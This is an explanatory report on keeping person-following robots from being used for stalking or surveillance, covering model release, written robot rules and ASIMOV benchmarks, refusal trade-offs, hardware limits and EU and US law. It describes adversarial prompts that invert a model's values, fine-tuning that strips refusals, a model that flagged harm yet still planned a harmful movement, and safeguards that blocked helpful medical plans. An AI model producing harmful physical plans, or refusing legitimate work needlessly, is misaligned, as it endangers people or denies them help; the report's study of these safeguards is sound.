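Withholding the movement models does less to prevent surveillance than to prevent harm done with robot hands, because someone whose robot can already walk or fly needs only software that decides where it should go. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the planning model can also direct a robot through functions the manufacturer supplies. In a demonstration, the model had Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot fetch a snack, and the code is public.

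Hansen and Xu don't report any tests of following people. This may be difficult with this model because its streaming version accepts only one image per second (Utomo, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2*), and a person can walk 1.5 metres in that time.

A company that hosts a model can also suspend a user's account or withdraw the model. Google told developers in *Gemini Robotics ER* that the previous version, ER 1.6, would shut down at the end of August 2026. The shutdown was part of a routine upgrade, but Google could also withdraw a model that people were misusing.

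Laboratories that want to share code more widely could check each user first. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that people who want high-risk code should prove their identity and state what they will use it for, as customers of gene synthesis companies often do. This might deter a stalker who doesn't want his name on file. But while a gene synthesis company can check every order, an approved user can pass software on to anyone, so an armed group would need only one sympathetic student with access to get the code.

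Staged release gives a developer time to notice misuse before releasing more capable versions. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, this way in 2019, publishing larger versions over about nine months. A robotics laboratory could start with a tracker for slow indoor robots and release the drone version later. But the delay helps only if someone detects the misuse, and stalking may go undetected because most victims never go to the police.

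Licences can forbid particular uses and give the developer grounds to cut off updates, blacklist a user or sue. Righetti and Boulanin point out that such terms can apply worldwide. Boston Dynamics prohibits customers from arming its robots. These penalties matter to a company or police force that needs repairs and has a reputation to protect. A licence clause would probably not have stopped the man in South Tyrol, who had already ignored an official warning for stalking.

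### What open weights give up

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't see how they use them, fix faults in their copies or take the copies back. Monitoring that runs on the developer's servers doesn't cover those copies.

Further training can also remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its skills intact, because the model learned to refuse through training that changed the same parameters that store its skills. Many person-following models have no refusals to remove. The published designs of TrackVLA and similar systems include no step that checks whether the robot should follow the person described.

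Keeping one model private has a limited effect while similar models are available or cheap to train. Restricting release is more useful when a model is much better than the open alternatives, but only until they catch up.

### Written rules for robots

General models that plan a robot's actions can refuse requests because they process language. A developer can put written rules, sometimes called a constitution, before each request and have the model check the request against them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for writing such rules and the ASIMOV benchmark for testing them.

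Some of the test questions are based on ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One AI model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edited the picture. The first model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions for the scene. Other questions came from American hospitals' injury reports and from moral dilemmas, including some from science fiction. A model's score is the share of questions on which its answer matches people's judgment of whether an instruction is undesirable.

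The rules came from the same kind of material. An AI model wrote a rule to prevent each bad outcome, and software combined the rules and removed overlaps. A model then looked for situations where a rule would give the wrong answer and amended the rule. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids robots from injuring humans, could prevent a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version allows the robot to minimise harm instead.

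The team also tested an adversarial setting, in which the prompt told the model to reverse its own sense of good and bad but still to obey any written rules. These are the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules | Normal setting | Adversarial setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Written rules made little difference in the normal setting because the model already agreed with people on most questions. They helped much more in the adversarial setting, but that result overstates their benefit because the prompt told the model to follow them strictly, which a real attacker would not do. The longest set of rules was also about 300,000 characters long, which would slow a robot down if it had to process them before each decision.

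In another test, a second model checked commands from a self-driving robot's main model, which the team assumed an attacker had already taken over. Without special prompting, the checker caught five of seven dangerous commands. It caught all seven when the team prompted it to reason step by step and stressed that the situation was real, not a video game. But the test included no safe commands, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

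The reminder about video games matters for agents trained in them, because a player in a shooter may ask an agent to follow a character and fire at them. A model trained on both games and robots would have to learn that the same instruction is unacceptable on a real street. This is an inference, as Sermanet and colleagues did not test game-trained agents.

One generated rule set has a rule that tells the robot to respect other people's privacy and another that requires consent before any action. A robot that applied the consent rule strictly could not search for an unconscious hiker. The benchmark scores combine all kinds of harm, so they don't show how well a model would apply either rule to surveillance.

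### Later versions of the ASIMOV benchmark

The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models can recognise physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 pictures with a physical limit for the robot to respect, such as a maximum lifting weight.

The best models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in about 92% of the written scenarios but did worse with videos. With the pictures, models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem because robots often need small models that can run on board. Extra training on 200 examples gave one of Google's robotics models the lowest violation rate in the comparison, so developers can fix some of these errors with little additional data.

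Google DeepMind introduced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests four abilities: refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits, stopping the robot in an emergency, keeping it from attempting tasks it probably can't do, and asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

The launch post gives no overall score for ASIMOV-Agentic, but Utomo lists the results of two other safety tests from Google's charts:

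| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

This is a large improvement within a few months. Hansen and Xu report that the new model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and let it continue once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that this kind of stop is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

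These tests measure protection against accidents. A robot that follows someone from three metres away could stay within its weight limit, avoid every collision and never come close enough to trigger a stop. A high score therefore gives almost no information about whether the model would help a stalker.

Newer work on robot safety has the same focus. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests six recent models and gives examples such as Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water and GPT-6 Astra carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. To prevent these failures, it adds three checkpoints to the robot's software, all using the same safety policy as the model that plans the robot's actions. Such checkpoints could also enforce a rule against following people, but they would need a way to recognise when following is wrong.

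### "Follow that person"

An instruction to follow someone does not show why the operator wants it. Sermanet and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a robot is told to deliver a cake, but the parcel contains a bomb. If the model has no trustworthy information about the parcel, no written rule can help it. Feng and colleagues warn that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous action.

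Suppose a rescuer and a stalker give a model the same instruction and the same camera images. If *x* stands for everything the model receives, then:

```
P(refuse | rescuer, x)  =  P(refuse | stalker, x)  =  P(refuse | x)
```

Each term is the probability that the model refuses. All three are equal because the model's decision depends only on *x*, which is the same for both people. If it refuses 90% of stalkers who send *x*, it also refuses 90% of rescuers who send it. Even a more intelligent model can't refuse the two groups at different rates without more information.

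The controller that moves the robot's legs or propellers receives even less information about the task. Its input might be a command to go half a metre forward and turn ten degrees left, which could be part of any task.

A model might detect misuse from the target's behaviour, for example by stopping the robot whenever the target tries to get away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 requests to follow someone comes from a stalker, and that the target tries to get away in half of those cases but in only 2% of legitimate ones, such as a children's game. Among 100,000 requests, the robot would stop for 50 of the 100 stalkers and for 1,998 legitimate users. That may be acceptable for a drone that films skiers, since its owner can start again, but it would be a bad rule for a rescue drone following a frightened, lost child. The rule would also fail whenever the target hadn't noticed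 the robot.

More reliable information has to come from outside the conversation. *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is insufficient because it doesn't determine what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site. For example, a rescue service could issue a permit for one search area and one day, and the robot could check it before following anyone. This would make someone other than the operator responsible for approving the use, though it would not reveal the operator's motives.

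Developers could make a companion robot follow only a person carrying a paired tag. The tag would signal consent, but a stalker could hide it in someone's bag, and the restriction would stop the robot from tracking a missing hiker who has no tag. The check also works only if the operator can't replace the software that runs it. Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests as well, but determined users can often get around these refusals.

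### What refusals cost

Refusals can also block useful work. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) measured this effect for robots that touch people in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*. They asked three models to plan the force and direction of a robot arm's movement in six tasks. Three were harmful (breaking a wrist, stabbing a man and strangling someone) and three were helpful (setting a dislocated wrist, making a surgical incision and massaging a neck).

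As a safeguard, the team added Asimov's First Law to the prompt and told the model to stop if its answer might break that law. They counted an answer as harmful or helpful if it contained a movement plan above a set force. Across 1,800 requests, the safeguard cut harmful plans from 53% to 19% and helpful ones from 50% to about 39%. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Harmful plans, before → after | Helpful plans, before → after |
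|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 84% → 27% | 75% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% → 32% | 44% → 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% → 0% | 31% → 18% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes flagged a request as harmful and then generated a plan for the movement anyway. A developer who checked only for a warning would have missed this.

A second experiment, on how hard a robot should grip, used 360 requests. The safeguard cut the share of harmful grips that models planned from 67% to 1.7%, but it also cut the share of helpful ones from 91% to 45%. The effect on helpful grips again varied by model. GPT 4.1 Mini still planned all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had refused every harmful grip without the safeguard, so adding it only reduced the share of helpful grips it planned, from 73% to zero.

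Xie and colleagues conclude that safeguards may interfere with useful skills, but their figures support this only for a crude rule in some models, since one model lost very little. They also counted plans without checking whether a "helpful" one would have helped a patient. All three models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Refusing harmful requests could block more legitimate ones when the task is following a person. The words "strangle" and "massage" help a model decide which request to refuse, but a stalker and a rescuer may phrase their requests identically.

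### Limits built into the machine

Geofencing, which keeps a drone out of listed areas, can stop careless pilots near airports, but armed groups have bypassed it using other flight software. It is also a poor defence against stalking, because a former partner's house is not on the list and adding every home would ground most drones. In January 2025, DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, replaced its mandatory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, saying that responsibility lay with the operator.

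The reverse arrangement, which restricts a robot to one approved area, is more promising for organisations. A warehouse could set its robots to stop at the gate, so an employee could not use one to follow a colleague home. Rescue teams would need a quick way to approve a new area, since they can't know in advance where someone will go missing.

Logs can record who gave each instruction and when. They can help prove misuse and may deter police officers or employees who know that someone will check, but they don't prevent the first misuse. A stalker who owns the robot can delete any log he controls. Encrypting the logs, as Boston Dynamics does with Spot's, makes tampering harder but also hides from owners what the robot records. The log should contain as little video as possible, because a complete record of the robot's journeys would itself be useful for surveillance.

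A light that shows when a robot is recording gives bystanders a chance to object or leave. It costs little and helps most with delivery and household robots whose operators mean no harm, but someone spying on a former partner can cover the light with tape.

Processing images on the robot protects bystanders' privacy from the company by keeping the images off its servers, but it also makes misuse harder to control, because the company can no longer monitor requests or cut off a user. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* describes combining the on-board model with separate software that judges safety and with controllers that prevent collisions and limit force, but an operator with full control of the robot might be able to leave out the software that judges safety.

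### Robots that see less

A robot can also avoid collecting some details in the first place. The width of an object in a camera image, in pixels, is roughly:

```
pixels  =  W · s / (2 · d · tan(α / 2))
```

*W* is the width of the whole image in pixels, *s* is the width of the object, *d* is its distance from the camera, and α is the angle the camera covers. For a camera covering 90 degrees and objects two metres away, the formula gives:

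| Image width | Face (16 cm) | Shoulders (50 cm) | Doorway (90 cm) | Chair leg (3 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 pixels | 26 | 80 | 144 | 5 |
| 64 pixels | 3 | 8 | 14 | 0.5 |

At the lower resolution, the robot can still find the doorway and see that someone is standing in it, but nobody could recognise a face three pixels wide. The chair leg also disappears, so the robot may run into it. The protection weakens as the robot gets closer, because the same face is about ten pixels wide from half a metre away.

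A depth sensor could detect the chair leg without recording what anyone looks like. The robot that searched six homes for furniture needed colour only to recognise objects, so a robot that just has to reach a known room might manage without colour, though it would be subject to the depth errors described earlier. Developers could also route the robot away from people, as Shome and colleagues did in simulation, but this can make its journeys longer.

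Software can also blur faces after the camera has recorded them. Utomo reports that Google's terms for its robotics models require developers to blur faces, and to notify identifiable people and get their consent before they come near the robot. Google can't easily check from its servers whether developers comply. Utomo also notes that Google uses data from free accounts to improve its products, so a developer who ignores the terms may be sending Google pictures of people who never consented.

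These measures reduce incidental recording and make it harder to identify strangers later. They do little to prevent deliberate following, because a tracker can recognise its target by clothing such as a red coat. An operator who wants sharp images can also fit an ordinary camera.

### Review before publication

Righetti and Boulanin want roboticists to consider misuse before they publish. In biology, the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv already screen papers for biosecurity and health risks, but the main preprint server for robotics has no comparable check.

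One proposal is to sort robotics research into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk, much as biologists classify laboratories by the dangers they handle. Low-risk work would face no extra requirements, riskier code would require some screening, and mainstream conferences and journals would reject unacceptable applications. Funders could require a risk assessment, and journals could treat a good assessment as a scientific contribution. Awards would be easier to introduce because they don't require the whole field to agree on a rule.

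Developers would first need training, since most technical universities don't teach students how others might misuse their work. Righetti and Boulanin recommend discussing misuse within core robotics courses, because students can dismiss a separate ethics course as irrelevant to engineering. For example, an instructor teaching person-following could ask how the robot would behave if the person objected to being followed.

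These are proposals, and no one has yet measured how much misuse they would prevent. Review would probably help most with careless releases, such as a polished drone tracker that its developers never thought of as a stalking tool. It can't stop a government laboratory that wants to build such a tracker, and one cautious team achieves little if another publishes the same method a month later.

### The pledge not to arm robots

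In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. The companies argued that armed robots that can reach places where people live and work would create new dangers and damage public trust in all robots.

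The pledge left out existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. It also covered weapons but not surveillance, so a signatory can sell the police a robot dog with cameras without violating the pledge. New York's police department announced in 2023 that it would use Boston Dynamics' Spot. Righetti and Boulanin call efforts like the pledge very narrow and want the field to discuss a wider range of unacceptable uses.

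Companies that signed the pledge also cannot fully control what happens to their robots after a sale. In May 2024, a robot dog carrying a rifle appeared in a Chinese military exercise in Cambodia. News reports identified it as a Unitree machine, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military. Both can be true if the army bought the robot through a dealer. Customer checks would stop an armed group from buying openly more easily than they would stop a resale. Ghost Robotics, an American company whose robot dog had appeared with a rifle in 2021, did not sign the pledge.

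### Google's revised principles

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone video. The company said it would not develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025, it removed both commitments.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the revision in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that protects people and supports national security. They also noted that AI had become a general technology that billions of people use.

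In its new principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But it now weighs a project's benefits against its risks, whereas it previously ruled out some uses regardless of their benefits. The old wording was also open to interpretation, because governments disagree about which kinds of surveillance violate international norms.

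Google has since begun working more closely with the military. In December 2025, the Pentagon chose a government version of Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. The announced uses were office tasks such as research and document work, so the selection is not evidence that Google's robotics models control military machines.

The published terms for those models mostly address accidents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids safety-critical uses, including in healthcare and transport, where a malfunction could injure someone. Google DeepMind (2025) also mentions an internal Responsibility & Safety Council in its account of robot safety. Such a council could stop a surveillance project before it reached customers, but Google's principles no longer require it to.

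## Which uses does the law forbid?

Neither EU nor US law generally forbids people to build, publish or own a robot that can follow a person. In both places, legality depends on who uses the robot and for what. The clearest ban is in the EU, where police may not use live face recognition in public places except in a few serious situations. Police have more freedom to follow someone without identifying them. Stalking is a crime whatever equipment the stalker uses, and armies are exempt from most of these rules.

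Suppose a drone or robot dog can keep a chosen person in view, and face recognition is an optional extra. Four users would face these limits:

| User | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Police with live face recognition | Forbidden in public places, with narrow exceptions | No general federal ban, but some states restrict it |
| Police without it | Probably outside the AI Act's ban, but data protection law for police applies | Brief observation usually needs no warrant, but prolonged tracking probably does |
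| Private individual | Stalking laws apply, and so does data protection law outside the home | Stalking laws apply, but there is no general federal privacy law |
| Army | Outside the AI Act | Limits on policing at home, few on watching an enemy abroad |

### Police with face recognition in the EU

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. Biometric identification means comparing someone's features with stored records to establish who they are. Under the Act's recitals, those features include gait, posture and body shape as well as the face. "Remote" means the person takes no active part, unlike a traveller who steps up to a passport gate.

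The ban applies only if a use fits every part of that description, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A police robot could easily fit. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists a mobile police camera that looks for wanted people's faces in a shopping mall as a banned use. A robot that walked through the mall with the same software would differ only in moving by itself. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also count an officer's body camera as remote if it can identify people and films a demonstration without a particular target.

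The guidelines' explanation of "real-time" suits robots less well than fixed cameras. Under the guidelines, a delay before identification is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. But a robot can stay with the person, so police could compare the face with their records an hour later and still know where the person is. A court might well call this real-time, since the guidelines describe real-time systems as a way to track people's movements, but the wording leaves room for argument.

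Publicly accessible places include streets, shops, parks and forests, whoever owns them. They don't normally include a gated housing estate or an office that staff enter with a badge, so the ban doesn't normally apply there. Other laws still limit when police may enter private property.

EU countries can allow live identification for three purposes:

- searching for missing people, or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
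- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

No exception applies until a country passes a law to permit it. Police then need a judge or an independent authority to approve each use, though in an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours. They must also assess the effects on people's rights, register the system, and limit where and for how long they use it. They can't arrest someone based on a match alone. Two trained people must separately confirm the match, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

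Search and rescue may fall outside the ban. Some countries treat the search for a missing person as an administrative matter rather than a criminal one. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that in that case, general data protection law governs the use of face recognition.

The ban covers use, not sale, so a company may still sell a biometric identification system. The Act classes such a system as high-risk, so its maker will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep logs and design it for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The check by two people is also a high-risk duty, so it is postponed too.

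### Does following someone count as identifying them?

Most of the trackers described earlier do not identify their targets. The AI Act's definition of remote biometric identification refers to a comparison with a reference database, and the European Commission's guidelines call that database indispensable. However, another paragraph of the guidelines states that systems for following people "can also be included", for example to see which way a suspect flees. The reasoning is that the third exception lets police locate suspects, and following someone is a way of locating them.

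These passages conflict if following alone is enough. They fit together if following counts only when a biometric comparison is part of it, for example when a robot matches a face to a police photograph and then pursues that person. This seems the better reading, because guidelines can't widen a definition in the Act itself. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. On this reading, the answer depends on how the robot recognises its target:

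| What the robot uses | Biometric data? | Stored record to compare? | Does the ban on police use apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer's selection of a moving figure on the screen | Little or none | No | Probably not |
| A description of clothes | No | No | Probably not |
| A record of build and gait made earlier in the same pursuit | Yes | Perhaps | Unclear |
| A photograph from a police file | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an exception applies |

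The system in *TrackVLA++* resembles the third row because it stores the target's appearance so it can find them again. A lawyer could call that record a database with one entry. The opposing argument is that a match shows only that the system has found the same stranger, not who that person is.

A tracker that falls outside the ban may also fall outside the high-risk rules. The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes biometric identification and several kinds of police analysis, but not following people. The Act might therefore impose no specific duties on the use of a police drone to follow a protester home without identifying them.

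Other laws still apply. Under national laws implementing the Law Enforcement Directive, police need a legal basis for collecting personal data and must not collect too much. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that police had interfered with a suspect's private life by using GPS for about three months to track a car he used, but that the interference was justified because they were investigating bombings. Following someone can thus affect their rights even when police already know who they are, and it would be harder to justify for a minor offence.

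### Private users in the EU

The AI Act places no duties on someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a similar household exemption, but courts interpret it narrowly.

The leading case concerned František Ryneš, a Czech man who put a camera on his house after someone broke his windows. The camera also filmed the footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was not a purely personal activity, because the camera covered public space outside his property. The decision interpreted an earlier law, but the GDPR uses the same wording. Filming someone in the street with a drone is even harder to call purely personal, so the drone's owner would need a legal ground for collecting the data. A stalker would have neither the person's consent nor a legitimate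 interest that outweighs that person's rights.

The exemption probably covers an owner whose robot films a dinner guest at home for private use, but it doesn't cover a manufacturer that keeps the footage to train models. Perlo and colleagues ask how anyone could opt out of being recorded by a robot in public, or even find out who controls the data. The GDPR gives bystanders rights against whoever controls the data, but they can use those rights only if they know whom to ask.

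Criminal law is more likely to stop a stalker quickly than a fine from a privacy regulator. A 2024 EU directive gives member countries until June 2027 to criminalise repeated or continuous surveillance of someone's movements using information technology, without consent or legal authority, if it is likely to cause serious harm. The offence doesn't depend on face recognition, so it fits a person-following drone better than the AI Act does.

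Drone safety rules also provide some incidental protection against surveillance. In the EU, a hobbyist must normally keep the drone in sight, except in "follow-me" mode, which the rules define as a drone following its own pilot. Someone who stays at home and sends a drone after another person therefore breaks the safety rules, regardless of privacy law. However, Perlo and colleagues point out that aviation authorities often rely on pilots' own declarations that a flight poses little danger to people nearby.

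### Brief observation and prolonged tracking in the US

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant from a judge for anything that counts as a search. The amendment doesn't restrict private individuals.

Two Supreme Court decisions give police considerable freedom to observe private property from the air. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers flew over a fenced yard at 1,000 feet and saw marijuana plants with the naked eye. The Court held 5–4 that this was not a search, because anyone in a passing aircraft could have seen the plants. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it reached the same result for a helicopter 400 feet above a greenhouse with missing roof panels. Justice O'Connor's deciding vote depended on whether the public often flew at that height. By her reasoning, police use of drones could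 become easier to defend as private drones become more common.

Both cases concerned a single look at a place, whereas *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned a record of someone's movements. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location data, 12,898 points in all, from a suspect's phone company without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search, because such a record can reveal a person's family, political and religious ties. It held that obtaining seven days of data requires a warrant, but did not decide whether obtaining less does.

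The closest case to a robot that follows people without identifying them is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). In 2020, a company working for the police flew planes that photographed about 90% of Baltimore every second, for up to 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but an analyst could trace a dot from a crime scene to a house, or to a street camera that showed the person more clearly. The police kept the images for 45 days. A federal appeals court ruled eight to seven that using this data was a search, because it let police deduce who people were and how they lived from where they went.

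The Baltimore decision is binding in only five states, including Maryland and Virginia. It also concerned a record of almost everyone, which police could search after a crime. A drone that follows one burglary suspect for 20 minutes is much more like an officer following on foot, so police probably don't need a warrant. If the drone followed the same person every day for a month, they probably would. The Supreme Court has not decided how long a drone can follow someone before police need a warrant.

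Cost, as well as law, used to limit surveillance. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), which concerned a GPS tracker on a car, Justice Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Few police forces could afford to have officers follow someone for weeks. One operator with many reliable robots could follow someone that long, which makes the legal limit more important.

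The kind of robot may matter too. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Court held that police carried out a search when they brought a drug-sniffing dog onto a suspect's porch. Sending a robot dog there to look for evidence would probably be a search as well. Police could have a better defence under *Ciraolo* if they used a drone to look at the same porch from above.

### State and city rules

States can set stricter limits than the Constitution does. Illinois requires police to get a warrant for most drone surveillance, with exceptions that include emergencies and searches for missing people. It also bans face recognition software on board a police drone during flight and restricts the software's later use on the drone's footage. Many states have no comparable limit on face recognition.

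Police can also use drones in ways that local rules don't cover. In *EFF to San Francisco Police* (2026), Lipton and Hussain write that the city's police have expanded their drone use beyond their written policy. They call a new draft policy inadequate and warn that it could permit general surveillance of the city. This is one side's account, since both work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the programme. The gap between practice and policy matters more as such programmes multiply. In *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026), Lipton notes that drones can watch areas patrol officers typically can't reach.

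State stalking and harassment laws apply to private stalkers, but some are poorly suited to covert surveillance. In Massachusetts, for example, criminal harassment requires conduct that seriously alarms the victim, so watching someone with a drone they never notice may not qualify. Illinois requires private parties to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, but that law exempts government agencies. The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR.

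### Bills on armed robots

Recent American proposals deal with weapons more than with surveillance. The most advanced is the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). It would ban the manufacture, sale, possession and use of armed robots, including drones, punishable by at least 18 months in prison. It would also be a crime to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain someone with a robot, armed or not, and victims could sue for damages. The bill exempts the military and lets police use armed robots to dispose of bombs, or to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger.

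The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, and in July it was still in a Senate committee, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). Boston Dynamics and two industry groups had testified in favour of the Senate version. Boston Dynamics had reason to support it, since the company already forbids customers to arm its robots and a law would bind its competitors too.

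The version of the bill that reached the House floor would require police to get a warrant for surveillance or location tracking only when the robot they use carries a weapon or "disrupter technology", and only where they would need a warrant anyway. This requirement doesn't cover an ordinary camera drone, although the Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that police would need a warrant to use a drone for either purpose. A Massachusetts Legislature summary of an earlier version describes a broader requirement for police robots that isn't limited to armed ones.

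Other states disagree about whether to exempt the police. California's legislature unanimously passed a bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Mintz reports that he argued it would prevent police from using robots in ways that could be beneficial. The dispute over a police exception returned the next year, according to the Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025). Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York bill that exempts police and a Montana bill that doesn't. A Rhode Island proposal would stop police from acquiring any robot dogs or drones, armed or unarmed. It is the only one of these bills that would directly limit the police's ability to follow people.

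In 2016, Dallas police ended a standoff with a sniper by killing him with a robot carrying explosives. San Francisco approved deadly police robots in 2022 (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*), but then reversed the decision and became the first city to ban them.

In June 2026, EFF argued that San Francisco's ban is too narrow to copy. It wants laws to cover both drones and ground robots, and to forbid pepper spray, tasers, rubber bullets and deliberate collisions as well as deadly force. It also wants cities to stop buying armed machines. One reason is a company's plan to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that would distract, ram or spray a gunman. EFF warns that such a drone could draw gunfire towards fleeing pupils, and says demonstrations on stationary mannequins don't show that it would work.

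A 2018 federal law forbids anyone to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration allows it, and Illinois bans weapons on police drones. Neither law stops police from arming a robot dog. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots, which is too strong a claim for drones.

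The Droning Company's *National Police Association Endorses the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act* (2026) reports that the association supports a federal bill to test drones against active shooters. According to DroneLife, these drones could carry strobe lights, speakers and devices that make distracting sounds, but nothing that existing law defines as a weapon.

Adam Bry, chief executive of the police drone supplier Skydio, has called it "ultimately misguided" for a company to ban uses it considers wrong. He was answering a question about the military, so EFF goes beyond what he said when it infers that Skydio won't restrict its other customers either. But his change of mind shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary limit.

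### Armies and the UN talks

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But if an army lends its tracking robot to the police, the Act's rules on police use apply.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 expressly permit armies to gather information about the enemy in war. The law limits what they may do with that information. For example, an army may not attack a civilian whom its drone has found.

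US law restricts the use of the armed forces for domestic policing, with exceptions. After Predator drones were used to monitor protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, Representative Jimmy Gomez introduced a bill to stop federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from using military-grade drones to monitor protesters, according to DefenseScoop (2025). A separate House spending measure would have barred the Department of Homeland Security from buying armed drones. ArcaMax reports that the text first covered the Pentagon by mistake and the House corrected it.

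Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force after the November 2026 meeting. A protocol adopted at that meeting could not have been in force yet, because a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 countries have accepted it. Guariglia reports that experts still warned that few rules exist.

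Even if negotiators agree on a treaty, it would not cover most of what this robot can do. Their working definition describes a weapon that can select and attack a target without human intervention. That excludes an unarmed robot that follows a dissident and a drone that finds a person but leaves the decision to fire to a soldier.

### Export controls

The EU's dual-use regulation requires licences to export listed goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It also covers "cyber-surveillance items", defined as those specially designed for covert surveillance of people by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Phone interception equipment and spyware fit this definition. The authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item when it may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

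A person-following drone mostly falls outside this definition because it gathers data with its own camera instead of extracting it from a phone or network. The Commission's 2024 guidelines for exporters exclude cameras that film people in public places. Under the guidelines, the definition could cover face recognition software that analyses stored video, but only if its makers designed it specially for covert surveillance.

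The drone itself may need a licence. The EU list includes drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight if they can stay in the air for at least an hour, or for 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly stably in gusts of about 46 kilometres per hour. Many consumer drones don't meet these thresholds. The list also includes some specialised robots, such as radiation-hardened ones, but has no general entry for robot dogs or humanoids.

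The EU's controls on listed technology don't cover basic scientific research or information in the public domain, meaning information available without restrictions on passing it on. Software in the public domain is exempt too. A laboratory that has trained a model for a listed drone might therefore need a licence to send it privately to one company abroad, but not to post it for everyone. This seems perverse because armed groups can download the public version, though requiring a licence for every publication would burden thousands of harmless projects.

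American rules have similar thresholds for drones and similar exemptions for published research and software. Since 2025, the US government has reviewed exports of large military drones much as it reviews those of fighter aircraft, which makes approval easier. Congress has paid more attention to imports of humanoids and robot dogs than to exports. McNabb (2026), in *Congress Introduces GUARD Act, Extending FCC Covered List Framework to Robotics*, describes a bill to require national security reviews of some foreign-made models. The bill could reduce the risk that a foreign company watches Americans through their robots, but it wouldn't affect an American who misused an American robot.

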